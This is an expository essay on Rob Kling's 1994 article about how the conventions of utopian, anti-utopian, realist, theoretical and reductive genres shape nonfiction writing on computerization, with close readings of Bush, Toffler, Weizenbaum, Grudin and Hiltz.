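# Rob Kling on how genre conventions shape nonfiction writing about computerization

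## Kling's 1994 article and what he meant by genre

Rob Kling was an American computer scientist who spent some thirty years studying computerization, by which he meant the adoption and use of computer systems in organizations and society, along with the social arrangements around them. In 1994 he published an article in the journal *The Information Society* about the books, magazine pieces and research papers on the subject. He argued that many of them follow the conventions of a few genres, much as romantic comedies and horror films do, and that these conventions limit what authors can tell readers about the social effects of computers.

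According to the Indiana Daily Student's *SLIS professor dies at 58* (2003), Kling worked at the Stanford Research Institute's Artificial Intelligence Center and at the University of Wisconsin-Madison before he joined the University of California at Irvine, and he moved to Indiana University in August 1996. He taught at Irvine for 23 years, so he wrote the 1994 article near the end of his time there. In *Rob Kling* (2003), Iacono, King and Kraemer described the research group he helped build at Irvine, which studied computers inside working organizations. John King recalled that Kling, though trained entirely in electrical engineering and computer science, was perhaps the group's strongest advocate of putting the social side first.

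Suzanne Iacono's memory of one field site, a firm the researchers called PRINTCO, helps explain the origins of Kling's 1994 article, which is about how people talk about technology. The firm had invested in a new system for planning its materials, and the researchers asked the staff what the firm was getting for the money. Nobody knew, though everyone was sure that somebody else in the firm did. The researchers concluded that people had believed their professional magazines, or the vendors and consultants. Iacono counted this among the first times the group noticed a gap between how people talked about a technology and what they did with it or got from it.

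Kling later popularized the name "social informatics" for the wider field. In *What is Social Informatics and Why Does it Matter?* (1999), he described it as "a body of research that examines the social aspects of computerization." His more formal definition covers the design, uses and consequences of information technologies, studied across disciplines and with attention to the institutions and cultures around them. Part of the reason for a new term was that the studies were scattered across the journals of several fields, each with its own vocabulary, and outsiders had trouble finding them. Robbin and Day, in *On Rob Kling*, note that he was not the first to use the name but call him the field's central figure.

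### What the article covers

In *Reading "All About" Computerization*, Kling (1994) examined popular, professional and scholarly writing whose authors claim to describe computerization as it is, how people use computers, and what social choices and changes follow. The author's claim determines whether a work is in scope. A forecast of office life ten years ahead counts, even if nobody can check it yet, because its author offers it as a description of the real world. As a rougher marker, Kling noted that bookstores and libraries shelve these works as nonfiction.

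Kling excluded openly fictional works (including science fiction), ethical studies, analyses of discourse "such as this article," and normative policy analyses, which argue about what governments or firms ought to do. Ethical writing is harder to exclude than fiction. One of his two main examples of writing hostile to computers, *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, is at least as much a moral argument as a description, and Kling himself called its argument primarily polemical. The book falls within his scope because Weizenbaum also makes confident statements about what existing systems do and what future ones will do.

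Kling left out analyses of discourse, so he never had to say which genre his own article belongs to. His conclusion still applies to it, since he wrote there that the conventions of any genre of social analysis emphasize some insights and obscure others. He also wrote that he did not believe anyone could develop "conventionless genres."

### How a convention limits a writer

Kling defined a genre as "any body of work that is characterized by a set of conventions." His examples were romantic comedies, impressionist paintings, horror films, newspaper editorials and popular movie reviews. He used "convention" to mean a habit of the genre, often an unstated one. His definition of genre is very loose, because it has no requirement about subject or form and gives no way to tell a convention from an opinion that several authors happen to share.

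Kling begins by arguing that genre conventions make a work easy to follow. Someone watching a romantic comedy knows roughly what a quarrel between the lovers means and where it will lead, so the writer doesn't have to explain it. But the same conventions make other material hard to use. In Kling's example, romantic comedy writers usually have trouble exploring boredom, or the long negotiations by which people get through ordinary days. A playwright could include one dull afternoon, but a whole play like that would no longer be a romantic comedy.

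Omissions required by a genre do little harm in fiction, because audiences know the conventions. People don't leave a romantic comedy believing that couples are never bored. Kling added to the older idea of genre by arguing that such omissions can mislead readers of nonfiction. A nonfiction writer presents a book about computers in offices as the truth about a world "out there." If the genre has no place for employees who refuse to cooperate with a new system, the book leaves them out. A reader who doesn't notice the convention may take their absence as a fact about offices, and so be misinformed even though the writer has written no false sentence.

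Kling worded the claim about authors cautiously. He applied it to people who work "wholly within" a genre, and said that conventions restrict what authors "can or will say," which covers both inability and unwillingness. In his conclusion, he wrote that conventions amplify some kinds of ideas and mute others. He was describing a tendency, so a book that occasionally breaks the pattern does not refute him.

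Kling gave less evidence for his claim about readers. He wrote that he had found scholars and professionals often unaware of the conventions in what they read, but he reported no survey or experiment to support this. The PRINTCO story supports the claim only weakly. It covers one firm, was recalled years later, and concerns people who trusted what they read or heard. They might have trusted it just as much had they known all about its conventions.

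Among the scholars Kling credited was John Cawelti, whose *Adventure, Mystery and Romance* (1976) is a study of formula fiction, or popular stories that follow a known pattern. Kling took two ideas from it. The first is that formula fiction can be worth reading despite its built-in limits. The second is what Cawelti called a moral fantasy, which in the romance is that love triumphs and lasts whatever the obstacles. Kling found two moral fantasies in writing about technology, one romantic and one tragic. He did not think the remedy was to balance them, because romances and tragedies rarely show people negotiating their way through a vexing problem.

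Kling took from the sociologist Gaye Tuchman's *Making News* (1978) the point that conventions operate before anyone starts writing. Tuchman described reporters as casting a "newsnet" around their favorite kinds of sources. In Kling's example, a story about a university changing its curriculum is more likely to include the views of deans and professors than those of students. He added that a database of newspaper articles has the same narrow range of views, and that unless someone designs it specially, a busy professional searching it gets no hint that anything is missing.

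Kling drew less on the economist Deirdre McCloskey, who then published as Donald. He cited her *If You're So Smart* (1990), on the stories economists tell, and John Van Maanen's book on how ethnographers write as evidence that academic conventions shape scholarship, but he did not discuss her argument. The citation still matters to his case because it extends his claim about conventions from novelists and reporters to scholars, including social scientists like himself. Without that, his theory would have covered only the faults of popular writers.

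Robbin and Day instead trace the work to Kling's research with Iacono on computerization movements, Kling and Iacono's term for organized advocacy that promotes computing as a means of social reform. They read the work as an application of sociological theories of ideology and of how groups frame an issue. The two accounts are compatible. Kling cited his research with Iacono when he introduced the idea that authors use different rhetorical strategies, but he explained genre itself through fiction, news and scholarship.

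### The five genres

In technological utopianism, the use of a specific technology is the key to a benign society. Even a pocket computer that understands speech is utopian in Kling's sense only if somebody bases a picture of a better society on it. In technological anti-utopianism, a broad family of technology is the key to a harsher and more destructive social order. In social realism, writers report in close detail how people use computers in particular settings, as a good journalist or ethnographer would. In social theory, they develop or test concepts meant to hold across many settings. In analytical reduction, researchers examine computerization through a few tightly defined concepts, often turned into measurable variables.

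Kling called the first two the utopian genres. He called the other three empirical because their authors start from systems already in use. He also mentioned expert surveys and personal reminiscences as genres, but said he chose these five because some are common and others are important for systematic analysis.

Kling also presented the five genres as ideal types, which are simplified pure cases that scholars use for comparison and that real examples match only in part. He thought many books and articles clearly fit one genre, but that hybrids were also quite common, and he gave them their own section. It is therefore useful to ask how far a given book follows the conventions of each type. The drawback is that a book that fits badly can always be classed as a hybrid, so no single book can show that the five types are the wrong ones.

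### From the 1990 report to the 1994 article

The article existed for more than three years before *The Information Society* published it in 1994, and the early version reads differently. Kling issued it as a technical report of his department at Irvine, *Reading "all about" computerization* (Kling, 1990), dated August 1990 and intended for a volume that Doug Schuler was editing for the publisher Ablex. In April 1991 he still described it as in press. In *Alvin Toffler and Technological Utopianism*, Kling (1991) recommended it to readers of Usenet, a network of public discussion groups that predates the web, after someone had praised the futurist Alvin Toffler's books on another forum. On 17 June 1991 he made the full text available on Usenet, about 1,420 lines in three files, with the 1990 title and date and the same abstract. By 22 June he was disputing a reader's critical summary of it.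 He became editor-in-chief of *The Information Society* in 1995, the year after the journal published the article.

Kling subtitled the 1990 version of his article "Five Common Genres of Social Analysis," and in its abstract he says that one can usefully divide the literature into five ideal types, each with strengths and weaknesses. In 1994 he changed the subtitle to "How Genre Conventions Shape Non-Fiction Social Analysis." He still lists the five genres in the new abstract, but adds that each genre's conventions limit the ideas authors can explore and communicate, and calls this a major theme of the paper.

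Kling changed the introduction between 1990 and 1994. The 1990 version went straight from hopeful and gloomy stories about computers to the genres, without defining genre or discussing romantic comedy. It mentioned conventions only briefly, when Kling promised to show how they shape some of this writing. He cited Tuchman once, for her concept of the newsnet, and did not cite McCloskey. He cited Cawelti's remark about love triumphant, but only in the conclusion. So the idea that genres have built-in limits was already in the 1990 version, and the Toffler post of April 1991 also describes the genres as giving "selective insight" with systematic limitations. By 1994 Kling had moved that idea to the beginning and given the reasoning for it.

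He also applied it more evenly. In the 1990 report, Kling gives social realists an unspoken motto, which says that they have observed some key settings carefully and will "tell you how it really is." In 1994 they promise only to "tell what I have seen." He also added a warning that social theorists tend to underplay events that do not fit their concepts. The report ends with the irony that the least trustworthy writing about computers is the most appealing to the people who build them. The article keeps the irony but follows it with the remark about conventionless genres and a plea for many different kinds of credible accounts.

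Some of the changes fix mistakes in the report. Kling had named George Orwell's *1984* as representative of technological anti-utopianism a few pages after excluding fiction, and he dropped the novel in 1994. Another correction matters to anyone quoting the report. In a passage where Kling prefers the empirical genres, the report refers to "the utopian and anti-utopian lines of analysis which I find more credible." The article changes this to "less credible," and the context makes clear that this is what he meant.

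Kling's 1990 report has a rough procedure for classifying a work, and his decision to drop it from the 1994 article is harder to understand than his other cuts. If an author dwelt on problems, Kling asked whether good outcomes were possible in the account and whether the author described the conditions that lead to them. If an author described computers leading to a benign world, he asked how well the author identified potential problems and their causes. These questions separate utopian and anti-utopian writing from everything else, but they don't help tell the empirical genres apart. Kling defined genre in the article, which he had not done in the report, but a reader who wants to classify a book using the article has to work from his descriptions and examples.

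## How utopian and anti-utopian writing shapes its claims

In most of Kling's utopian examples, the author describes what a machine could do for one person and then describes a society that is better because of it. The claim about society depends not only on engineering but also on who pays for the machine, who knows how to use it and who would rather not use it. Kling complains that utopian authors rarely discuss these things. Anti-utopian authors make a similar jump, but to a bad society.

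### From a device to a better society

In *As We May Think*, the engineer Vannevar Bush (1945) described an imaginary desk called the memex, which would store a person's books, letters and notes on microfilm and project them onto screens. The user could call up two items and tap a key to join them permanently, building a "trail" of linked items to replay years later or copy for a friend. Kling dated the essay to 1948, but *The Atlantic Monthly* published it in July 1945. He also called the memex a computer, though Bush described a desk that worked with film, levers and photocells.

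After describing the desk, Bush imagined how professionals would use it. A physician with a puzzling patient would run through similar cases, a chemist would have the whole chemical literature in the laboratory, and "a new profession of trail blazers" would link items together. Bush also wrote that humanity's spirit should presumably rise once people could review their past and their problems more objectively. Kling admired the vision because it came when scientists thought of computers as machines for doing arithmetic. He objected that Bush described the memex as it would work if everyone cooperated. For example, Bush's lawyer can consult the trails of "friends and authorities," but Bush doesn't explain why busy lawyers would share theirs.

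Bush's full essay is less utopian than the excerpts Kling chose. Bush admitted that he had ignored technical difficulties of all sorts. He explained that Leibniz's calculating machine could not come into general use because building one took more labor than it saved, which is the sort of condition Kling wanted authors to discuss. His sample memex trail concerns people who resist useful innovations, such as the Europeans who failed to adopt the Turkish bow, but he never asked whether people might resist the memex. He ended by warning that humanity may perish in conflict before it learns to use its recorded knowledge well.

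Bush inspired Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who set out to "augment human intellect" at the Stanford Research Institute about fifteen years later. Engelbart hoped to help diplomats, executives and scientists understand and solve complex problems. His team built a working system that included the mouse, hypertext and text that several people could view in different ways. In the 1990 report, Kling included a footnote, which he later cut, remarking that people mostly worked alone with these inventions, on prosaic tasks like editing memos. He added that the team seemed to have done little to help those professionals solve practical problems. He cited no study for this, but the example is useful because he doubted the social result even though the technology succeeded.

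Kling discusses artificial intelligence mainly through *The Fifth Generation*, a book by the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck about Japan's plan to build reasoning machines. Joseph Weizenbaum, whom Kling classed as an anti-utopian, reviewed it for The New York Review of Books and quoted its description of a robot that would bathe and feed old people and never tire of their repeated stories. Feigenbaum and McCorduck granted that human caretakers ought to do this, but set the point aside because humans "grow bored, get greedy, want variety." They ended the book with Adam Smith's vision of universal opulence, in which plenty frees people from dependence on others.

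Kling objected that they described these machines working under ideal conditions and ignored the conditions in which people would probably use them. In the 1990 report, he also asked who would stop to help at a roadside accident in a society whose main virtue was greed. That argument is weaker, since the passage he quoted praises abundance and independence and doesn't recommend greed.

Some authors argue by historical analogy. The British writer Tom Stonier, in a 1983 book that Kling quoted, argued that the industrial economy had eliminated slavery, famine and pestilence, and that the post-industrial economy would likewise eliminate authoritarianism, war and strife. The analogy fails because the industrial economy had not ended famine. John Sculley, a former chairman of Apple, argued from the Renaissance. He credited printing with breaking the hold of the church and feudal interests on Europe,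 and expected hypermedia, simulation and artificial intelligence to transform education in the same way.

### Toffler's intelligent environment

Kling quoted at greatest length from "The Intelligent Environment," a chapter in Alvin Toffler's best seller *The Third Wave* (1980). The book divides history into waves of technological change. The second wave turned agricultural societies into industrial ones. Toffler thought the third, which he linked to computers and microelectronics, among other things, was replacing industrial society.

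Toffler coined many words, among them "infosphere," "technosphere," "prosumer" and "electronic cottage." Kling allowed that new words sometimes capture new social patterns better than old ones do. He noted that many of Toffler's never caught on but still helped to frame a seductive description of social change. For example, Toffler uses the chapter's title phrase, "intelligent environment," to cover office minicomputers, home computers and the chips in washing machines. A firm's decision to buy a computer and a family's decision to buy a washing machine then look like parts of a single movement that nobody has to decide on.

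Toffler's examples nearly all favor his thesis. He reports that American spending on distributed computing was $300 million in 1977 and was forecast to reach $3 billion by 1982, and that there were an estimated 300,000 home computers. He describes The Source, a commercial network whose subscribers could read the news, book hotels and play chess with someone a thousand miles away. He also quotes a scenario in which a house named Fred detects a possible leak in its roof and calls the roofer once its owner agrees. The forecast came from a market research firm, and the scenario came from a man who distributed microcomputers. Such sources are unlikely to tell a writer much about customers who regret their purchase.

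Kling pointed to less exciting changes in how Americans got information. Television news cut stories into segments of 30 to 90 seconds, and there was some evidence that functional illiteracy was rising. He found Toffler's optimism hard to take seriously when many people struggled to read a refrigerator manual. Kling did not mention that Toffler discusses illiteracy in the same chapter. Toffler wrote that millions of people could not get jobs because they could not read forms and instructions, and suggested that machines would soon speak the instructions aloud, so that reservation clerks and repairmen could work by listening. He did not ask whether employers would hire people who could not read.

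Kling charged that Toffler ignored cost constraints, which is not quite right. Toffler does mention costs, but only as low or falling. He writes that The Source is available for "minuscule costs" and that home computers will soon sell for little more than a television set. Kling answered that many small colleges and community groups still could not afford adequate computing in the 1990s. He also pointed out that Toffler assumed administrators and purchasing agents, who would have to approve the spending, would be enthusiastic.

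In his 1991 Usenet post, Kling complained that Toffler devoted "ONLY ONE PARAGRAPH" of the chapter to possible problems. This is nearly right. Toffler asks seven questions in that paragraph, including whether machines will take over, whether Big Brother will tap our toasters and whether our minds will atrophy. In the next paragraph he replies with counterquestions. He suggests that spreading computing over thousands of machines may weaken a totalitarian state, and he draws on two works of fiction for support, John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider*, whose hero sabotages a government's computer network, and Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*. He concedes that "the verdict is not yet in," then begins the following paragraph with "What is inescapably clear." Shortly afterward he ends the chapter's discussion of problems by adding that computers break down and make errors, some of them dangerous.

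Kling's choice of chapter helped his case, because in the next one Toffler visits a Hewlett-Packard factory in Colorado and doubts that it is a workers' paradise. Toffler imagines his old workmates from the foundry asking about pay, grievance procedures and the safety of the materials. They would also assume, rightly in Toffler's view, that some people there give orders and others take them. Kling wanted more writing of this kind. He credited Toffler with raising important questions about how technology changes the information people get and what they do with it, but complained that Toffler caricatured the answers.

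### Weizenbaum on databases, Mowshowitz on offices

In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum began with a real system, the data bank of current events that *The New York Times* was building. It would accept only material that the paper's typesetting machines produced as a by-product. He called the computer an instrument for destroying history, arguing that as subscribers came to rely on the data bank, it would determine what counted as fact, and that a "supersystem" would soon supply historians with their conclusions.

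Kling thought Tuchman's point about reporters' favorite sources strengthened this warning. But Weizenbaum named no virtues of news databases and no conditions under which they might do little harm. Kling thought professional historians were less likely than students or other professionals to be limited to what a database contains, because historians check events against original sources. He also disliked how confidently Weizenbaum announced that somebody would soon build the supersystem.

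Weizenbaum was more careful in his review of *The Fifth Generation*, published in The New York Review of Books on 27 October 1983. He doubted that the Japanese project would fully succeed, but he mostly objected to the world that would follow if it did. He wrote that an intelligent newspaper that learned what angered its reader could pass the information to the police, and that schools were sitting children down at computers before anyone had worked out what was wrong with the schools. He thought that whether people let machines settle their values would depend on their willingness to surrender to convenience, and he complained that Feigenbaum and McCorduck told readers they had no choice.

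Weizenbaum's criticism is very close to Kling's criticism of utopian writing, and he made it more than a decade before Kling's article appeared. But his review has some of the certainty that Kling disliked, because he wrote that "we are well on our way" to the world he feared. Feigenbaum and McCorduck answered with an open letter in The New York Review of Books, calling him "the Torquemada of computing."

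In a 1986 article that Kling quoted, Abbe Mowshowitz argued that managers had already reorganized clerical work in large offices on the model of the factory, and that office automation would carry the process further. He expected most clerks to face stricter discipline. He also expected many professionals and managers to lose autonomy gradually, as computers monitored them and their jobs were broken into smaller tasks.

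Kling replied that professionals often have the power to resist such changes, and that some had used computers to make their own jobs more interesting. Mowshowitz dismissed studies of these variations as concerned with "minutiae." Kling traced the argument to Harry Braverman, who held that managers under capitalism computerize to control workers by degrading their jobs. Kling thought this theory left out other motives, such as improving a product to compete or better controlling expensive resources other than labor. Yet he called it important because it ties computerization to managers' interests and takes their wish to control labor seriously.

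### The conventions they share

Kling thought that utopians and anti-utopians tell their stories in much the same way, although their values are extreme in opposite directions. They usually write about the future. They universalize, treating one kind of experience with a technology as everyone's. They reduce people to one or two groups, as Mowshowitz does when he puts clerks on one side and professionals and managers on the other. And they portray technology as dominating social life, as Weizenbaum does when he describes a data bank that determines what a society remembers.

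Mowshowitz fits the genre less closely than this list suggests, because he wrote about "most" clerks and "many" professionals, allowing for exceptions. Kling's point still holds in part, since Mowshowitz showed little interest in who the exceptions were.

### Four limits

Kling thought these ways of writing produced four limits, one of which concerns conflict. Utopian accounts largely leave it out, while anti-utopian accounts make it one-sided, with a government or ruling class dominating people who barely resist. Kling instead described a world of shifting coalitions, where conflict is more intense in some places than others. He pointed out that Americans who took the ideals of the Declaration of Independence seriously had to fight for them, first in a revolution and almost two centuries later in the marches and sit-ins of the civil rights movement.

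His other example was Sculley's account of the Renaissance, in which the printing press brings about social change without bloodshed. In the 1994 article, Kling says he has examined how Sculley underplays the conflict with the Catholic Church, but the details are in a footnote he had cut. There, Kling wrote that church officials fought the spread of literacy with inquisitions, excommunications and swords. He added that Italy, where the Renaissance began, was not much richer at the end of it, while Spain accumulated immense wealth from its colonies and remained intellectually repressive. The point about Italy hurts Sculley's analogy most, because Sculley had wanted to show that the right technology would strengthen the American economy.

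Both genres also simplify what people know. In utopian accounts, people have whatever skills they need. Toffler, for example, expected small machines to do away with the "specially trained computer priesthood." Anti-utopian accounts vary more. Some describe skilled people who use technology in ways that damage important values, and others describe elites who keep the key skills to themselves. Weizenbaum wrote of systems that nobody understands. Kling thought most people were somewhere in between, able to do some tasks well, muddling through others with help from coworkers, and confused about a few. He cited no study for this here, though it fits common experience in offices.

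When technology causes problems, utopians propose more technology. Kling cites the designer Buckminster Fuller, who thought it almost pointless to teach people to drive cautiously and argued for safer cars. Fuller had a good case, since better car design has saved many lives. Computers in schools are a better example. Enthusiasts discussed what the machines could do and ignored overcrowded classes, weak teachers and schools that spent much of their effort regimenting students, any of which could stop the machines from helping.

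Anti-utopians understate the value of new technology and forget that older technologies had problems too. Kling illustrated this only in the 1990 report, using the example of cars. Early in the twentieth century, Kling wrote, people considered cars a clean technology because horses left large pools of manure on busy street corners when it rained. By the 1950s, smog had changed their minds. The example also counts against utopians, who in 1910 could have correctly predicted that cars would rid the streets of manure without foreseeing the smog.

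The last limit is that authors in both genres write as if the changes they foresee are virtually certain once somebody develops a technology and it spreads. Kling called this causal simplification "a fatal flaw" because it presents one set of possible social changes as the only likely one. It leaves out what he called social contingencies, the social conditions that determine whether a technology works and whom it helps or harms.

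Kling didn't explain why only this one of the four flaws is fatal, but his examples make the reason fairly clear. Resistance, uneven skills and bad schools are all contingencies. An author who leaves them out removes the main reasons to expect a different outcome, so the predicted one seems certain. Adding a strike or a confused user to the story would not repair the flaw if the ending stayed fixed, because the author would still have to say what the ending depends on.

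An author might also have a good reason to leave out a contingency. If computers are about to become very cheap, a writer may reasonably spend little time on people who can't afford them. Kling shows that these authors gave no argument for their certainty, but he rarely tried to settle whether each of them was wrong about the future.

### Why Kling defended both genres

Kling nevertheless called utopian and anti-utopian writing "important and legitimate forms of speculative inquiry." Governments and firms have to decide which technologies to develop, fund and regulate before anyone can observe the results, so somebody has to think about what might happen. Utopian authors give people hope and a sense of direction. Anti-utopian authors provide a counterweight, though Kling worried they could also encourage despair. Both kinds of writing are easy to follow because they explain events by simple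 causes, which Kling considered both their greatest strength and the source of their limits.

Kling warned against using utopian writing as a plan. He wrote, without naming any there, that organizations that computerized from utopian blueprints often found that the technology cost more and did less than the writers had suggested. He illustrated the mixed effects of utopian hope by quoting a history of American design in the 1930s, whose authors thought that faith in the machine had helped hold a battered country together but had also led people to deny problems they could already foresee.

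Kling best explains the difference between a possibility and a forecast in another footnote that was left out of the 1994 article. Jet planes, he wrote, make it possible for a family to eat dinner in a different time zone every night next week, but most families will eat all their dinners in the same one. That doesn't make jet planes useless. But a writer who describes the traveling family, though right about what planes allow, tells readers almost nothing about how people will live.

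The same distinction applies to Kling's pocket computer that understands speech. Bush imagined a machine that "types when talked to" in 1945. In 1980, Toffler reported that terminals could recognize a thousand words and that forecasts of when computers would handle natural language ranged from five years to more than twenty. Ordinary phones now understand speech. Kling's criticism did not depend on the device failing, and its success does not show that Toffler was right about people who cannot read. Testing that would require checking whether employers now hire them and let them work by listening.

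## What the three empirical genres show and what they miss

In 1989, the journalist Frank Derfler opened a *PC Magazine* review of group scheduling software by describing how tedious it is to arrange an office meeting. Bringing together three or more busy people, plus a room and a slide projector, takes at least three phone calls, and one conflict means negotiating again. Scheduling programs instead checked the proposed time against everyone's electronic calendar. The simpler ones counted anyone with an open slot as attending, while others prompted people to confirm.

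Derfler wrote that even the best of these programs is "utterly useless if people aren't willing to play the game" by keeping their calendars current. He offered a technical remedy, a calendar that pops up while another program is running, so that someone who agrees to a meeting by phone while typing a memo can enter it at once. Kling agreed that this was a valid point, but he complained that Derfler, who had titled his review "Imposing Efficiency," never explained how or why anyone would impose it.

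### Who keeps the calendars

Grudin (1988), in *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, examined the same kind of software by asking who would do the extra work and who would benefit. CSCW stands for computer-supported cooperative work, or software for groups. Kling cited the version that Grudin revised for a journal in 1989.

Grudin drew on data that Ehrlich had reported in 1987. Managers and executives kept electronic calendars mainly because their secretaries maintained them. Professionals without secretaries were much less likely to keep them. So when a manager tried to schedule a meeting with subordinates, the program would treat the subordinates' empty calendars as free time and book over their real commitments. In Kling's reading of the 1989 version, even people who did keep calendars had trouble if they spent much of the day in meetings elsewhere, because they made new commitments there that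 their calendars did not show.

The program worked little better for managers who wanted to meet each other. Ehrlich had found that a manager's "free time is never really free," and that a manager might reject the whole system after someone filled an open hour without asking. It was wiser to check with the secretary, as people had done before the software.

The benefit therefore went to whoever called the meeting, usually a manager, and the extra work went to subordinates. Grudin thought this also helped explain why companies built the feature, since the managers who made the final design decisions could easily see how a scheduler would help people like themselves. A firm could order its staff to keep calendars and replace those who refused, but he doubted that any firm would think a scheduler worth the trouble. Kling called this uneven split of work and benefit a "political economy of effort,"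 in which some people can create work for others.

Kling (1991) gave some evidence that the calendars had failed. Citing a study by Christine Bullen and John Bennett, he wrote in *Cooperation and Control in Computer Supported Work* that several widely adopted office systems included group calendars but that people rarely used them. Low use is consistent with Grudin's explanation but does not prove it, since clumsy early software could also have discouraged people from using the calendars.

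Later evidence gives both Derfler and Grudin some support. In *When Are Group Scheduling Tools Useful?*, Tammaro reported a field test of a newer scheduler in a MITRE Corporation department spread over several locations. Participants found it easy to use, and 90% wanted to keep it, so better software evidently helped. But problems remained when some people did not use the scheduler or lacked access to it.

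### Social realism

Kling counted Grudin's analysis as social realism. He wanted alternatives to utopian writing that avoided its four limits and, above all, identified social contingencies. Grudin identified one when he found that a scheduler's success depended on who had a secretary.

Kling's other main example was a 1984 report by Karen Sheingold, Jan Hawkins and Cynthia Char on several ethnographic studies of computers in classrooms. The pupils used databases, a mathematical game and LOGO, a programming language designed for children. Teachers had different ideas about how the programs related to their lessons, so they fitted them into their classes in different ways.

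When two girls worked together in LOGO, one took control of solving the problem and the other typed in the program. The study's title, "I'm the thinkist, you're the typist," comes from this pair. Kling called the division educationally inappropriate, but it is a sensible way to finish an assignment quickly. He used it to show that people organize themselves to get their work done, whatever broader goals advocates of classroom computing have. A teacher who checked only whether the program ran would not have known that one girl had mostly practiced typing.

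In the 1994 article, Kling added that in some other groups, all the students helped both solve the problems and enter the programs. This makes the example less one-sided, but he did not say how many groups worked each way, so a reader cannot tell whether the thinkist and the typist were typical.

Kling thought social realism often suffered from this "particularism." Social realists rarely compare their setting with others or draw out concepts that apply elsewhere. In 1994 he also warned that realists who tell a tight story may leave out whatever doesn't fit it. Realists also have little to observe when a technology is not yet in use.

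Grudin's paper is an odd example of the genre because the criticism of particularism largely doesn't apply to it. Grudin did no fieldwork on calendars, and he applied his question about effort to other technologies. Recorded voice messages, for example, save the speaker time because talking is faster than typing, but they take more of the listener's time because nobody can skim a recording. He thought electronic mail had done better because everyone shares its benefits and burdens about equally. Because his idea explains all three technologies, it is close to what Kling called social theory.

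### Social theory

One of Kling's examples of social theory was "reinforcement politics," the idea that organizations computerize in ways that shift influence toward the people who already have the most resources and away from those with fewer. He had developed it with James Danziger, William Dutton and Kenneth Kraemer in a book about American local governments, but a researcher could look for the same pattern in a hospital or a bank.

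He explained the web model, which he and Walt Scacchi published in 1982, at more length. The model treats a computer system as a collection of equipment, applications and techniques, not just a machine with certain capabilities. Each of these has costs and skill requirements that people can identify only in part. Kling and Scacchi used the term "production lattice" for the network of people who produce and consume the services of any one piece of technology. The web is formed by the ways these people depend on each other. The network also depends on local infrastructure, belongs to a larger set of social and economic relations, and is constrained by the organization's past commitments.

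A researcher applying the model to a group calendar would start with the software, then study the secretaries who enter appointments, the technicians who keep the network running and the managers who call meetings. Older decisions would matter too, such as a rule that only managers get secretaries. Derfler's pop-up calendar would change only the software in this web, which is a good reason to expect the same program to succeed in one office and fail in another.

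Kling reported that researchers had used web models to study the US military's worldwide command and control system, the conversion of inventory systems in manufacturing firms, software development in insurance firms and desktop computers in offices. So the concepts carry over between settings, and researchers can use them to decide what to look for in a new one. But it is hard to see what would count against the model, because almost any outcome has something to do with context, infrastructure and history. Kling mentioned no case that the model had failed to explain.

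Kling worried more about readers. Theorists need specialized terms, and their writing is often far removed from situations that people can picture. Kling himself explained web models by quoting a two-paragraph summary from a 1988 article by Geoff Walsham, Veronica Symons and Tim Waema. The summary includes the terms "production lattice," "macrostructure" and "focal computing resource." A manager deciding whether to buy a scheduler would probably prefer to read Derfler.

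Kling also thought there were too few good theoretical studies that rested on evidence. Social scientists could write them, but they more often published realist accounts, sometimes using an existing theory to sharpen them. He thought every social analysis, including a realist one, contains theoretical assumptions, even if the author never states them. Theorists' assumptions are easier to dispute because theorists state them.

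### Analytical reduction

In the strictly quantitative version of analytical reduction, scholars turn every key concept into a variable, measure it and calculate how the variables are related. Kling's example was *Productivity enhancement from computer-mediated communication* (Hiltz, 1988), a study of computer conferencing, in which groups hold written discussions through a shared computer system. Hiltz gave people questionnaires before and after they used one of four systems. She argued that productivity gains depend on a complex interaction of social and technical systems.

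Hiltz, Kerr and colleagues (1985), in *Determinants of Acceptance of Computer-Mediated Communication Systems*, gave the details of what appears to be the same study. Kling wrote of four conferencing systems, but one of them was a large corporation's internal electronic mail system. Of the 935 people sampled, 38% answered both questionnaires, the second after four months of use.

The researchers based their main productivity score on users' own answers. The score mostly reflected whether people thought the system had improved the quality and quantity of their work, whether they found it useful overall and whether it made others easier to reach. It therefore measured how productive people thought they had become, so someone who enjoyed the system but got no more done could still score highly.

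On all four systems, this score correlated most strongly with whether people had expected, before using the system, that it would make them more productive. The perceived skill of the group's leader appeared to come next. People also reported larger gains if they valued what other members wrote and, once the researchers had allowed for expectations and motivation, if they spent more time online. In the passage Kling quoted from the 1988 paper, Hiltz added that strong competitive feelings may hamper productivity. The choice of system mattered less. In the statistical models that combined all the users, it ranked only fifth or sixth among the predictors, or did not appear at all.

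The result about expectations has at least two explanations. Hopeful users may have put more effort into the system and actually gained more from it, or people who had predicted a benefit may have been inclined to report one later. The questionnaires can't distinguish between these explanations because both the expectation and the benefit are the user's own opinion. The staff at PRINTCO were sure that somebody in the firm was benefiting from its new system, which shows how little such a belief can depend on anyone's experience. Under either explanation, someone choosing a system from a review of its features would miss much of what was associated with user satisfaction.

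Hiltz and colleagues acknowledged the weaknesses of their sample. More than a third of responses came from one American system, and about half of its respondents were executives preparing for a White House conference on productivity. On a commercial system open to the public, the researchers sent more than 3,000 messages to get just over 200 replies, and they expected these volunteers to be unusually favorable. On the Swedish system, only 22% answered both questionnaires. Many users there never received their online reminders because an international network had changed its protocols partway through the study.

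Each system had different users doing different tasks, so the researchers could not tell whether the system, the users or the tasks had caused a difference in results. They argued that a finding that held on all four systems was likely to hold more generally. That is a fair argument for the importance of expectations, but not for the rest of their results, because the best combination of predictors differed markedly from system to system.

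The genre's strength is that it allows comparisons a single observer could not make. For example, the researchers randomly assigned new users of the American system to receive online lessons, a phone call offering help, both or neither. The lessons seemed to increase the time people spent online, while the call made no difference to how much they used the system. An ethnographer might well have met a user who was grateful for the call, but would have had no way of knowing that calls had no average effect on use.

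Kling also included studies without numbers if they examined a few tightly defined concepts. For example, he and Suzanne Iacono wrote a case study of how one organization developed a complex computerized inventory system, then searched it for episodes and relationships that supported or undermined three models of how organizations make choices. In the rational decision making model, people choose the means that best serve the organization's goals. In the organizational drift model, the outcome emerges without anyone steering toward it. In the partisan politics model, groups pursue their own interests.

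The 1994 article describes this test without giving its result. Kling had given it in a footnote to the 1990 report, where he wrote that partisan politics had the most support. The omission is unfortunate, because the result shows what the method can do. Someone who only told the story of the inventory system could have left all three explanations standing. (Kling dated the study to 1988, but he probably meant an article he and Iacono published in 1984 on the control of information systems after their introduction.)

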